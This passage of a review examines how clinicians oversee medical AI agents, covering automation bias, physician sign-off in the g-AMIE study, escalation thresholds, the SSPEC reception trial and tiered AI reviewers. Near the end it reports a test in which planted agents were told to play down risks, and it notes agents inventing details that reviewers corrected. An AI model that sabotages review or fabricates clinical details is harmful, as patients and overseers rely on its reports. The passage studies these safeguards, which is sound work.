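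Older evidence from real patients comes from electrocardiogram machines, which have long printed an automatic reading of the heart's rhythm. In a study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted about a quarter of the readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. They caught about three quarters of the errors, more than twice the share in the message study, probably because the tracing appears alongside the reading and a doctor who can interpret it can check the reading at a glance.

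In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), participants diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. AI improved accuracy overall, and accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations. That figure is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right, so it does not measure how many of the AI's errors participants caught. If the AI was rarely wrong, they could have accepted most of its errors and still produced this figure. The trial is good evidence that an accurate tool can make care safer, but it does not show that people review such a tool well. It is therefore not evidence against the argument in *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) that hospitals cannot rely on clinicians as a failsafe.

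### Why errors slip past

Several things contribute to the automation bias in these experiments, one of which is that errors are rare. A doctor who has approved 200 sound renewals in a row has learned that checking is usually a waste of time. Biro and colleagues suspected that the 14 sound drafts had this effect on their participants, and Dratsch and colleagues relied on the same effect when they made the first ten suggestions correct. So as agents improve, clinicians may well catch an even smaller share of the agents' errors.

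People also defer to a computer more often when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a problem with agents because, while a doctor can check an electrocardiogram in seconds, an agent's recommendation may depend on a dozen searches in several record systems.

Time pressure makes all of this worse, since a clinician reviewing forty renewals in one sitting has little time to open laboratory reports. But it cannot be the whole explanation. Qazi and colleagues gave participants an average of 12.5 minutes per case, more than many doctors have for an entire appointment, and bad advice still misled them.

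Fluent text probably also makes errors harder to spot, because a well-written sentence can sound more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. Clumsy errors are easier to spot. The cardiology clinic's scribe once turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", which no cardiologist would approve. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their cancer treatment, which is much more dangerous because the same line could appear in a correct note.

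Omissions are hard to catch because they leave nothing on the page to correct. If a patient mentions that penicillin once made her throat swell and the scribe leaves this out, the doctor will notice only by remembering the remark. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that AI checkers are very bad at catching omissions. The researchers showed them pairs of notes, one complete and one with a single flaw, and recorded how often they scored the flawed note lower, where guessing would give 0.50. Depending on the checker's design, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was a false or added statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

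The little evidence on doctors does not show the same pattern. Fox and colleagues point out that Biro's doctors caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is weak because it rests on only four faulty drafts, but it suggests that doctors' main problem is not that omissions are invisible, since they also missed errors that were visible in the draft.

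Reviewing clinicians cannot catch some errors because they relied on the same wrong information as the agent. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes in simulated visits where an interpreter made 20 mistakes. The scribes' notes repeated 55% and 60% of them. When the interpreter misstated what the patient said, the rates were 80% and 100%. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language hears the same wrong version, so the note matches her memory and she signs it. The same would happen if the agent and the doctor both relied on a blood result that the laboratory had filed under the wrong patient.

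### Do reviewers lose their skill?

A doctor who cannot do a task well is unlikely to be good at checking it. If years of approving an agent's work weaken a doctor's own ability, the doctor will catch a smaller share of its errors, and the clinic may not notice as long as the agent performs well.

Most of the current debate started with a 2025 study of Polish colonoscopy centres. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. The study looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before the centres introduced the system with the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study suggested that doctors who were used to the AI had become less able to find adenomas without it.

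Critics have good reasons to doubt that using AI eroded the specialists' skill. The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies in total compared with 795, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something, which would be just as harmful when they worked without AI but easier to reverse.

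AI may also help people learn. A system that points at a polyp gives a beginner immediate feedback on what to look for. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six doctors into independent practice and found that those who had trained with AI performed better than those who had not. Six doctors are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that AI could strengthen doctors' skills as well as weaken them.

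It is uncertain whether any of this applies to approving notes and prescriptions, because spotting polyps is a visual skill, while writing a note requires a doctor to decide what matters and how the facts fit together. Raka and colleagues argue that trainees learn to reason by writing notes, because people remember material better when they produce it than when they read it. They worry about "never-skilling", in which a trainee who has only ever edited AI drafts never develops the judgement needed to edit them well. They suggest that trainees first write notes by themselves, and later do regular exercises with the AI switched off. This is sensible, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

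### What helps reviewers catch more

Asking the AI to explain its advice has worked poorly as a safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites one by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors. An explanation from the model that made the error gives the doctor no independent evidence.

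Warnings from other models have worked better. In a trial published in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 doctors to assess six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's accuracy, averaged from the ratings of three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small. Since the doctors saw both cues together, the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light would fail if all the models made the same mistake, and a green light on a wrong answer might make doctors more likely to accept it.

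Highlighting can direct attention to omissions from AI summaries. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a tool that highlights sentences in the original record that are important and probably missing from the summary. A language model scores each sentence for its importance and for whether the summary covers it. The researchers used labelled examples to set the score thresholds so that, on average, the tool would miss at most 15% of the omissions.

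In 75 reviews, the share of omissions that clinicians found for themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3% with the tool. Including the omissions the tool had highlighted, the share was 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. The 60.3% figure is a better guide to what doctors would find in a hurry, when they may ignore the highlights. Even that increase would cut the number of missed omissions by a fifth. The tool is much less useful on long records. For hospital discharge summaries, it had to highlight about two thirds of the sentences (236 of 359) to meet its target, which gives it little advantage over reading the whole record.

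A second AI checker could also search for omissions before the doctor sees the note. Fox and colleagues got the best results when they told the checker to list every fact in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. This caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. If a doctor catches a third of errors and the checker independently catches 36.9%, together they catch

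1 − (1 − 0.333) × (1 − 0.369) ≈ 58%.

That would be a large improvement, but it is optimistic. The doctor and the checker may miss the same errors, and a doctor who knows that software has already checked the note may read it less carefully.

Doctors could also be required to commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* used a similar sequence, in which physicians gave an answer, saw the model's response and answered again. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and revealing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are very imprecise, and the study was not designed to test whether answering first counters this bias, so it may still help somewhat. But a doctor who had to reach her own decision on every lisinopril renewal before seeing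 the agent's would save very little work.

Clinics could also insert deliberate errors into the drafts. Raka and colleagues propose this for training, with simulated patients and increasingly subtle errors, but have not tested it. The method would also let a clinic measure the share of errors its doctors catch, a figure that the formula requires and few hospitals have. If a clinic added 20 faulty renewals to a month's work, all blocked from reaching a pharmacy, and the doctor caught 12, her catch rate would be 60%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 78%, so the clinic would need to repeat the exercise or pool the results of several doctors. The result may also overstate her usual catch rate, because the added errors make faults more common and she may start looking for them.

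## Physician sign-off on patient interviews conducted by an agent

Most of those experiments tested tools that produce one draft or suggestion at a time. Vedadi and colleagues used an agent called g-AMIE to test whether physicians can review an agent's whole interview with a patient. g-AMIE questions the patient by text chat, then drafts a clinical note, a list of possible diagnoses, a plan and a message to the patient. A primary care physician checks these drafts later.

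AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for diagnostic conversations. The "g" in g-AMIE stands for "guardrailed", because the system may not give individual medical advice. The researchers define such advice as a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, or a recommendation for that patient, such as a test, drug, referral or change of diet.

### How the agent and the physician share the work

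g-AMIE consists of three smaller agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. A dialogue agent takes a general history, asks questions that help it choose between possible diagnoses, and finally summarises what it has heard so that the patient can correct it. A guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice. A third agent writes the note and the message.

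The note follows the SOAP format, named for its four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the possible diagnoses) and plan. The agent writes the first two parts, then uses them and the transcript to work out the other two, so a mistake in the first two can carry over into the rest. In one case, the agent missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely in the assessment.

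The physician reviews the case on a web page called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with 10 outpatient physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. All 10 physicians wanted access to the transcript, which lets a reviewer compare the note with the patient's own words. The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or requests a follow-up consultation.

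The cockpit holds back the diagnosis and plan until a physician releases them. This makes it a more reliable limit than the guardrail agent, which can misjudge whether a reply contains advice.

### A case of stomach pain

One of the study's fictional patients is Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old with burning stomach pain. g-AMIE chooses the interview questions but has no authority over her care. She tells it that the pain gets worse after meals, that she has lost two or three kilograms, and that her father had stomach ulcers. She occasionally takes omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, and she takes ibuprofen for headaches. When the agent summarises her answers and asks what it has missed, she mentions that her vomit looked like coffee grounds, a sign of possible bleeding in the stomach.

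The agent tells her that this could be significant. She asks whether it could be cancer, and the agent replies that it can't discuss specific possibilities, that a doctor will review her case, and that she will get instructions by email.

At this point, nobody with the authority to make decisions knows about the possible bleeding. Amy was played by an actor, so this did no harm, but a real clinic would have to make sure that a case like hers did not sit in a queue overnight. The researchers' definition of medical advice, read literally, would even bar the agent from telling her to go to hospital.

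The agent then drafts a message that gives a peptic ulcer as the most likely diagnosis and lists stomach cancer among the alternatives. It proposes an urgent endoscopy (an examination of the stomach with a camera), an acid-reducing drug twice a day and a referral to a specialist. The reviewing physician has the authority to decide on these proposals. The physician adds a warning that Amy should go to hospital if the vomiting returns before her endoscopy, especially if there is blood, and then approves the message.

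The warning is an important addition, but the review left gaps. The message includes advice to avoid alcohol and greasy food but no advice to avoid ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers and make them bleed. It also omits the new drug's name and dose. In the comparison group, a nurse practitioner or physician assistant interviewed the same character, asked directly about blood, and learned that Amy's stools had also been black and tarry, another sign of bleeding. g-AMIE's assessment includes only the vomit. A reviewer who has only the transcript can't account for information the patient never gave.

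The cockpit also has no way to place orders, so in a real clinic someone would still have to book the endoscopy promised in the message.

### The comparison with clinicians

The study used 60 such cases, half of them involving conditions that physician assistants are expected to handle independently under UK guidance. An actor played the patient in each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 other clinicians (10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants). The clinicians also worked by text chat, had to withhold advice, and wrote their own notes and messages.

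Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases in the cockpit, and 19 more rated the results. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) reports that the actors, reviewers and raters did not know who had conducted each interview. But some may have guessed, because g-AMIE wrote much longer notes and replies than the clinicians did.

| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
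| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviewer kept to the restriction | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Interviewer definitely gave individual advice | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| First-choice diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Raters judged the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

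g-AMIE also covered more of the warning signs that the case writers considered important, 64.2% against 40.0% and 51.7% in the clinician groups. A good clinician would not ask about every item on such a list, so the gap partly reflects how exhaustive the agent is.

The figures on the restriction are less reliable than they look, because only one person rated each consultation and people disagree about what counts as advice. When three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed 80% of the time. In one of the new interviews, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. The rater did not count this as definite advice, but a stricter rater might have.

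### What the physicians' review added

The reviewers approved 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but the raters considered their decisions appropriate in only half of the cases. In 43.3% of cases, the raters thought that the reviewer had not edited the message properly. A clinic that tracked only its approval rate would miss the problems the raters found.

Raters judged that the edits improved the diagnoses in four of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The agent's diagnoses were already good, so editing had less room to improve them and more room to make them worse, whereas the clinicians' diagnoses tended to improve with editing. Edits to g-AMIE's plans improved the advice on follow-up but generally made the choice of tests worse.

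This does not prove that the patients would have been safer without a reviewer. Ratings of the diagnoses don't reflect warnings like the one in Amy's message, and adding such warnings was among the most common edits. The reviewers and raters also had no shared setting in mind, so a reviewer who shortened a note for a busy colleague could be marked down by a rater who wanted a complete record.

Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented. This is much better than the result in Biro's study of drafted messages, and having the transcript on the screen may have helped. But the researchers based the finding on reading through examples and did not calculate the share of errors that reviewers caught. Automation bias is also hard to judge because the reviewers didn't know which cases came from software.

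### Time and mental effort

The reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the clinicians'. The researchers' main figure is that review takes about 40% less physician time than a full consultation. It comes from a comparison with an earlier AMIE study, in which primary care physicians conducted whole consultations by text chat. Different physicians took part, and the researchers had chosen harder conditions for the new study, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the new arrangement.

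The time saved by review also depends on what it replaces. Suppose a typed consultation takes 20 minutes and the review takes 12. If the physician asks for a follow-up in 6.7% of cases, and each follow-up takes another 20 minutes, the average rises to 13.3 minutes and the saving falls from 40% to about 33%. A physician who could handle the same problem in a 12-minute video call would save nothing. Even good drafts do not always save time compared with the physicians' own baseline. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, physicians rated the AI's drafts about as good as their own reports, but their review time did not change.

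To assess cognitive load, the researchers gave seven of the reviewers a modified NASA-TLX questionnaire after the study and then interviewed them. The physicians described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing staff at once. They rated the work from memory, and the researchers had no score for an ordinary consultation to compare it with. The results therefore suggest that reviewing is hard work, but they don't show whether it is harder than interviewing the patient.

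The length of g-AMIE's notes is a likely cause. Reviewers have to read every extra sentence and perhaps check it against the transcript, and they can more easily overlook an important detail in a long paragraph. They complained that the account of the patient's symptoms often came as one large block of text, and they wanted bullet points. They also put effort into cutting text, such as the agent's justification for each possible diagnosis. Those justifications might help a physician who doubted the diagnosis, but one who agreed still had to read them.

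g-AMIE's longer notes also had benefits. The raters found them more complete, and the researchers found no significant correlation between length and ratings. The reviewers rated their experience as fair or better in 80% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 65% of the physicians' cases and 75% of the other clinicians', which suggests that people can prefer a longer review if the material is better.

A better cockpit might reduce the effort. The reviewers wanted to call the patient, order tests or arrange emergency care, but they could only send the message or ask for a follow-up. In ordinary supervision, a physician who has a small doubt can ask the nurse practitioner what the patient said, or ask the patient directly. When the review is separate from the interview, the physician doesn't have to be available during the chat, but needs another appointment to ask the patient a quick question.

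### Limits of the simulation

The clinicians' low scores are weak evidence of how they perform in practice. Physicians learn to form and discuss a diagnosis as they take the history, but in the study they had to withhold it, type everything and follow rules they had not been trained in. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants had more experience than the early-career physicians, which also makes the difference between those two groups hard to interpret. Stutz and Harris warn against concluding that g-AMIE is superior to clinicians.

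A later simulation, *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), suggests that the format matters. In 120 telehealth consultations, primary care physicians matched or outperformed a newer system, AI co-clinician, in every area of consultation quality. For example, the physicians scored 84% on the list of possible diagnoses, and the system scored 73%. The two studies tested different systems, so the format may not fully explain the reversal.

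The reviewers in the g-AMIE study had no training for their task either, and might improve with practice. But they were working on invented cases, with no other patients waiting. Although the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome, no patient could be harmed and no reviewer could face a complaint.

### AMIE with real patients

The next study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), took place in a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. There, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, framed as topics to discuss with their clinician. A physician watched each chat live through a shared screen, but nobody approved AMIE's messages before patients saw them. *Study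 in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) reports that *The Lancet* has since published the study.

The seven supervising physicians never stopped a chat, though they could have done so for any of four reasons: a risk that someone would come to harm, serious distress caused by the AI, potential clinical harm from the conversation, or a request from the patient. After each chat they spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. Brodeur and colleagues report three interventions of this kind. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. But Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports corrections or additions in as many as six chats.

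No chats were stopped, which is encouraging, but 100 chats are too few to rule out a stop rate of about 3%. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone the clinic's staff had judged to need emergency care, so it did not test how AMIE handles an emergency. A physician was there to correct mistakes, so the results apply only to AMIE under supervision.

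The clinicians who saw the patients afterwards kept authority over diagnosis and treatment. They were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the visit, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they had not had a chance to read these documents. The study team sent the documents by email, outside the clinic's record system. When a resident (a doctor in training) saw the patient, only the resident received the transcript. The attending physician who oversaw the final plan would have been partly accountable for a visit shaped by a conversation whose transcript they had not received.

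In the other 44 surveys, clinicians found the material helpful in 75% of cases, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, they said their work had shifted from gathering information to verifying it. Some found it inefficient because the transcript arrived outside their usual preparation time and they reviewed the same patient more than once.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Raters found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians', but they considered the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript.

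Live supervision used more physician time than an ordinary visit unless the visit itself became much shorter, because one physician watched the chat and another saw the patient. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at Alan Health, where a general practitioner has to rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. This catches problems sooner than g-AMIE's later review, but a clinician still has to be available.

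Counsel, an online medical service, reports that its physicians already use a system much like g-AMIE's with real patients. The system includes a "Clinician Cockpit" and drafts messages for physicians to review. Counsel is describing its own product and does not present a study of how well the review works.

Better evidence may come from a randomised trial that Google is running with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that the trial would compare Google's AI with standard practice in online care. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing. Schaekermann and Chen did not say whether a physician would approve the AI's advice before patients received it, so the trial may not test g-AMIE's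 form of sign-off.

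## How agents pass uncertain cases to clinicians

In the g-AMIE study, a physician reviewed every case. Clinics that want to save more of their doctors' time can let the agent finish routine cases by itself and escalate only the rest. Patients then depend on the agent to recognise the cases it should not handle alone.

### From signal to response

Escalation starts with a signal that a case may need a person. The simplest signal is a fixed rule. For example, the lisinopril agent might have to stop whenever a patient's potassium is above a certain level. Staff can easily check that a rule works, but rules cover only the dangers that someone thought of in advance. A confidence score, the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, can cover unexpected problems, but it fails when the agent is confident and wrong. A clinic can also have a second model read the agent's work and score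 it.

If the agent gives a confidence score, the clinic has to choose the threshold below which the agent passes a case to a doctor. With a threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.80, doctors will see more cases, and fewer dangerous cases will go unreviewed.

The agent then sends a handover message. A good message would give the potassium result with its date and source, the reason for stopping, what the agent has already done and how many tablets the patient has left. If it said only "Potassium uncertain, please review", the doctor would have to reconstruct the case. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a study of office tasks, provides some evidence for including the agent's steps. Participants who looked only at an agent's final output judged it correctly in one of 10 reviews, compared with 17 of 23 when they cross-checked different sources of information. Participants chose how to check, so those who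 cross-checked may simply have been more careful. Still, one of the errors was hard to detect from the output alone and showed up in the agent's intermediate steps.

The doctor can approve the renewal, change it, take over the case or ask for more information. The clinic also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. A patient with two tablets left could run out if the agent holds the renewal, but issuing it could harm a patient with high potassium. The clinic might alert a second doctor after four hours and have someone phone the patient after a day. If the patient may be bleeding, as in Amy Zhang's case, four hours could be too long, so the agent would need permission to send the patient to hospital without waiting for a reply.

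### Missed cases and false alarms

Suppose an agent handles *N* cases, and a share *p* of them need a clinician. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of those cases that it escalates. Its specificity, *c*, is the share of the other cases that it correctly finishes by itself. Then:

missed cases = *N* × *p* × (1 − *s*)

escalated cases = *N* × [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)]

In this invented example, 20 of 1,000 renewals (2%) need a doctor. With a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, the agent escalates 17 of the 20 and misses 3. It also escalates 98 of the 980 renewals that do not need a doctor, so the doctor receives 115 cases. The table compares this threshold with two others, also invented.

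| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | Escalated | Escalated unnecessarily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 95% | 80% | 1 | 215 | 196 |
| Middle | 85% | 90% | 3 | 115 | 98 |
| Permissive | 60% | 98% | 8 | 32 | 20 |

False alarms are common because few cases need a doctor. At the middle threshold, about 85% of escalations are unnecessary, and a doctor who learns this may start to dismiss them quickly. If she wrongly dismissed a fifth of the 17 necessary escalations, the number of patients who needed a doctor but did not get proper attention would rise from 3 to more than 6.

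A clinic cannot tell from an agent's escalation rate how many cases the agent missed, because 115 escalations could include all 20 patients who need a doctor or none of them. It has to check some of the cases that the agent finished by itself, but missed cases are hard to find this way when they are rare. If the agent missed 3 of the 885 cases it finished by itself, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 30% chance of including any of them.

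### A trial at a hospital reception desk

The best evidence on escalation in live care comes from *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model*, a randomised trial in Shenzhen, China. It tested SSPEC (site-specific prompt engineering chatbot), the reception agent described in El Arab's nursing review. Patients asked it where to have a blood test, which department treats a cough or how to take aspirin.

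The researchers randomised 2,185 patients and analysed 2,164, according to El Arab and colleagues. Patients in one group spoke to a nurse face to face. Those in the other spoke into a microphone and heard SSPEC's answer read aloud. A nurse reviewed and corrected the answer only if an alarm went off. Twenty nurses switched between the groups every four hours.

*From general to specific* describes an alarm that combined three checks. The first compared each answer with phrases that express doubt, such as "I'm not sure". In the second, GPT-4 judged whether the answer was risky. The third compared the answer with information about the hospital.

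| Result | Nurses with SSPEC | Nurses alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.39 |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 4.37 | 3.42 |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.27 |
| Factual accuracy (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 4.23 |
| Safety (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| Conversations with repeated questions | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Conversations with negative emotion | 2.4% | 7.8% |

Some of the benefit probably came from politeness. In the researchers' earlier comparison, a nurse's answer of "Area B on the first floor" scored 2 for empathy, while SSPEC's longer version, which wished the patient a nice day, scored 4. Patients also knew whether they were talking to a nurse or a machine, which may have affected their satisfaction. The drop in repeated questions is more persuasive, since it suggests SSPEC's answers were more useful the first time.

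The differences in accuracy and safety were not statistically significant, but an average safety score is a poor way to detect rare dangerous answers. If one answer in 1,080 scored 1 instead of 5, the average would fall by less than 0.004. One of the researchers' examples of an unsafe answer was to a parent whose child was wheezing and suddenly struggling to breathe. SSPEC gave directions to the children's department on the third floor before it mentioned the emergency department. The nurse sent the family straight to emergency and offered to warn the staff there. An alarm could easily miss an answer like SSPEC's, because both departments were real options and the mistake was the order in which SSPEC gave them.

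SSPEC gave 40 problem responses in the trial, and the alarm missed six of them, a sensitivity of 85%. The published rates imply only two false alarms, far fewer than the 98 in the invented example, so nurses had to review only 36 of 1,080 conversations. With just 40 problem responses, however, the sensitivity estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 94%, or between about two and 12 missed responses out of 40. The task also suited the alarm, because when a chatbot lacks a fact such as the pharmacy's location, its reply often expresses uncertainty in words that software can detect. If an agent has matched a blood test to the wrong patient, its output may show no sign of uncertainty.

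The trial's statistics are probably too confident. The protocol planned to compare patients as if they were independent, and El Arab and colleagues point out that the analysis apparently did not account for nurses and shifts. About 54 patients in the nurse group spoke to each nurse, on average. If one nurse is brisk, all her patients may give low ratings, so 54 ratings of her work contain less information than ratings of 54 different nurses. Statisticians call this clustering, and estimate its effect with the formula

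design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of patients per nurse and ρ measures how similar their results are. With *m* = 54 and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 3.65, and 1,084 patients count for only about 297. If the same correction applied to both groups, the differences in satisfaction and repeated questions would still be clear. SSPEC's small advantage in readability (3.86 against 3.71) would no longer be statistically significant.

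The trial's planned outcomes did not include whether patients reached the right department, whether anyone came to harm or how long the nurses worked. Nurses were asked in a questionnaire whether SSPEC had reduced their workload, but their impressions don't measure the time they spent reviewing answers or helping patients later. The trial also enrolled only people aged 20 to 60, leaving out the older patients who use hospitals most.

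### Tiered Agentic Oversight

A clinic could try to reduce false alarms by having other AI models review a case before it reaches a clinician. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a system with up to three tiers of AI reviewers, modelled on how nurses, physicians and specialists share work. One model decides what expertise the case needs, and another assigns the reviewers to tiers. Each reviewer gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate.

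A single recommendation is enough to propose escalating a case, but the next tier can refuse it and return it with feedback. The second tier accepted 85.0% of the cases it received, and the third accepted 70.1%. A final model combines the opinions, and the system can request human review.

The system escalated cases to human review more often when its confidence was high, because it classified many of the cases with confidence above 0.90 as high-risk or critical. A finding of dangerously high potassium, for example, can be made with high confidence and still need a doctor to act on it. A clinic that escalated only low-confidence cases would miss some of the most urgent ones.

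Letting each tier refuse to escalate a case means more urgent cases can be missed. Suppose each of three tiers recognises 90% of urgent cases, and all three must agree before a doctor is called. If their errors are independent, only 0.9³, or about 73%, of urgent cases reach the doctor. If any tier could call her directly, 99.9% would, but she would also get many more false alarms. Kim and colleagues' tests support putting the strongest model in the first tier. Removing that tier did the most damage, and a system with its strongest model there was almost as safe as one that used it in every tier.

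The researchers compared the system with other methods on five safety benchmarks and report that it did best on four. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it responded appropriately to 64.6% of prompts designed to provoke unsafe medical answers, against 60.6% for the next best method. On triage, it scored 62.0% against 57.1%. The triage test measures whether the system chooses the option that fits a given value, such as fairness or risk aversion, so 62.0% is not the share of patients who would get the right care. Results on another of the five, MedSafetyBench, are difficult to interpret because the paper defines lower scores as safer but treats the system's higher score as the best. None of the five benchmarks measures how many urgent cases the system failed to escalate.

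Six doctors also worked through 20 triage scenarios. They made their own decisions first, then saw the system's assessment and commented on it. Their feedback raised the system's score from 8 correct answers (40%) to 12 (60%), and no correct answer became wrong. The doctors' own average was 51.8%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if changes were equally likely to help or harm, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight.

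The doctors also disagreed about how well the system had done. The reliability of their averaged ratings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.61 for whether human oversight was necessary and 0.26 for whether the output was appropriate. For confidence in the system's safety it was −0.10, which means essentially no agreement. Such disagreement complicates any measure of escalation, because a clinic can't calculate sensitivity until its doctors agree on which cases needed a doctor.

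### Do similar reviewers fail together?

A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of urgent cases. Among 200 urgent cases, the first misses 20. If their errors are independent, the second catches 18 of those, leaving two that both miss. If both reviewers miss the same cases, the second catches none of the 20.

Kim and colleagues list shared errors as a limitation, especially when the reviewers use the same underlying model. One of their experiments suggests that the problem is real. When agents simply voted, accuracy stopped improving at about 63% after three or four agents. Accuracy should have kept rising with more voters if their mistakes were independent and each was right more often than wrong. The tiered system did better, reaching 68.6% with six agents before its accuracy fell slightly.

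The researchers also planted agents with instructions to play down risks, and the tiered system withstood them better than two other systems did. This is a useful test of sabotage, where the planted agent's disagreement with the others gives them a chance to correct it. It doesn't test for blind spots that the agents share, which cause no disagreement.

Repeating the same check is not a reliable substitute for an independent one. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, had one model answer questions about financial reports while a stronger model scored the answers and sent them back for revision. They allowed an error rate of up to 5% among answers released without human review. The actual rate was 5.7% when they released answers after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95, and 8.2% when they released them after three scores of at least 0.90.

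Using models from different developers may help, but they can share weaknesses. In Fox's tests of clinical notes, the AI checkers were bad at noticing omissions in every design tested. A clinic would probably benefit more from a different kind of check, such as a simple program that compares the name and date of birth on a blood test with those on the prescription. The program would catch a mismatched patient even if the agent's reasoning was convincing.

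### Where to place human review

Cho and Sun propose that, before the system goes live, experts judge a sample of the answers it would have released. The organisation then picks the threshold that automates the most work while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit, with a stated level of confidence.

The number of judgements depends on how strict the limit is. Suppose a clinic tests a single rule and the experts find no errors in *n* released answers. It can be 90% confident that the true error rate is below a limit α if

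(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.10.

The clinic would need 45 flawless answers for an error limit of 5%, but 2,302 for a limit of 0.1%, which would be more suitable for dangerous prescribing errors. Any errors in the sample, or several competing rules, would raise these numbers. In the financial study, even with 5,000 expert judgements, the system could release only about 24% of answers, with an error rate of 1.2%, and people had to handle the rest.

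The guarantee also assumes that the models and the mix of cases stay the same. If a supplier updated its model or a clinic began using the agent for sicker patients, the experts would have to start again.

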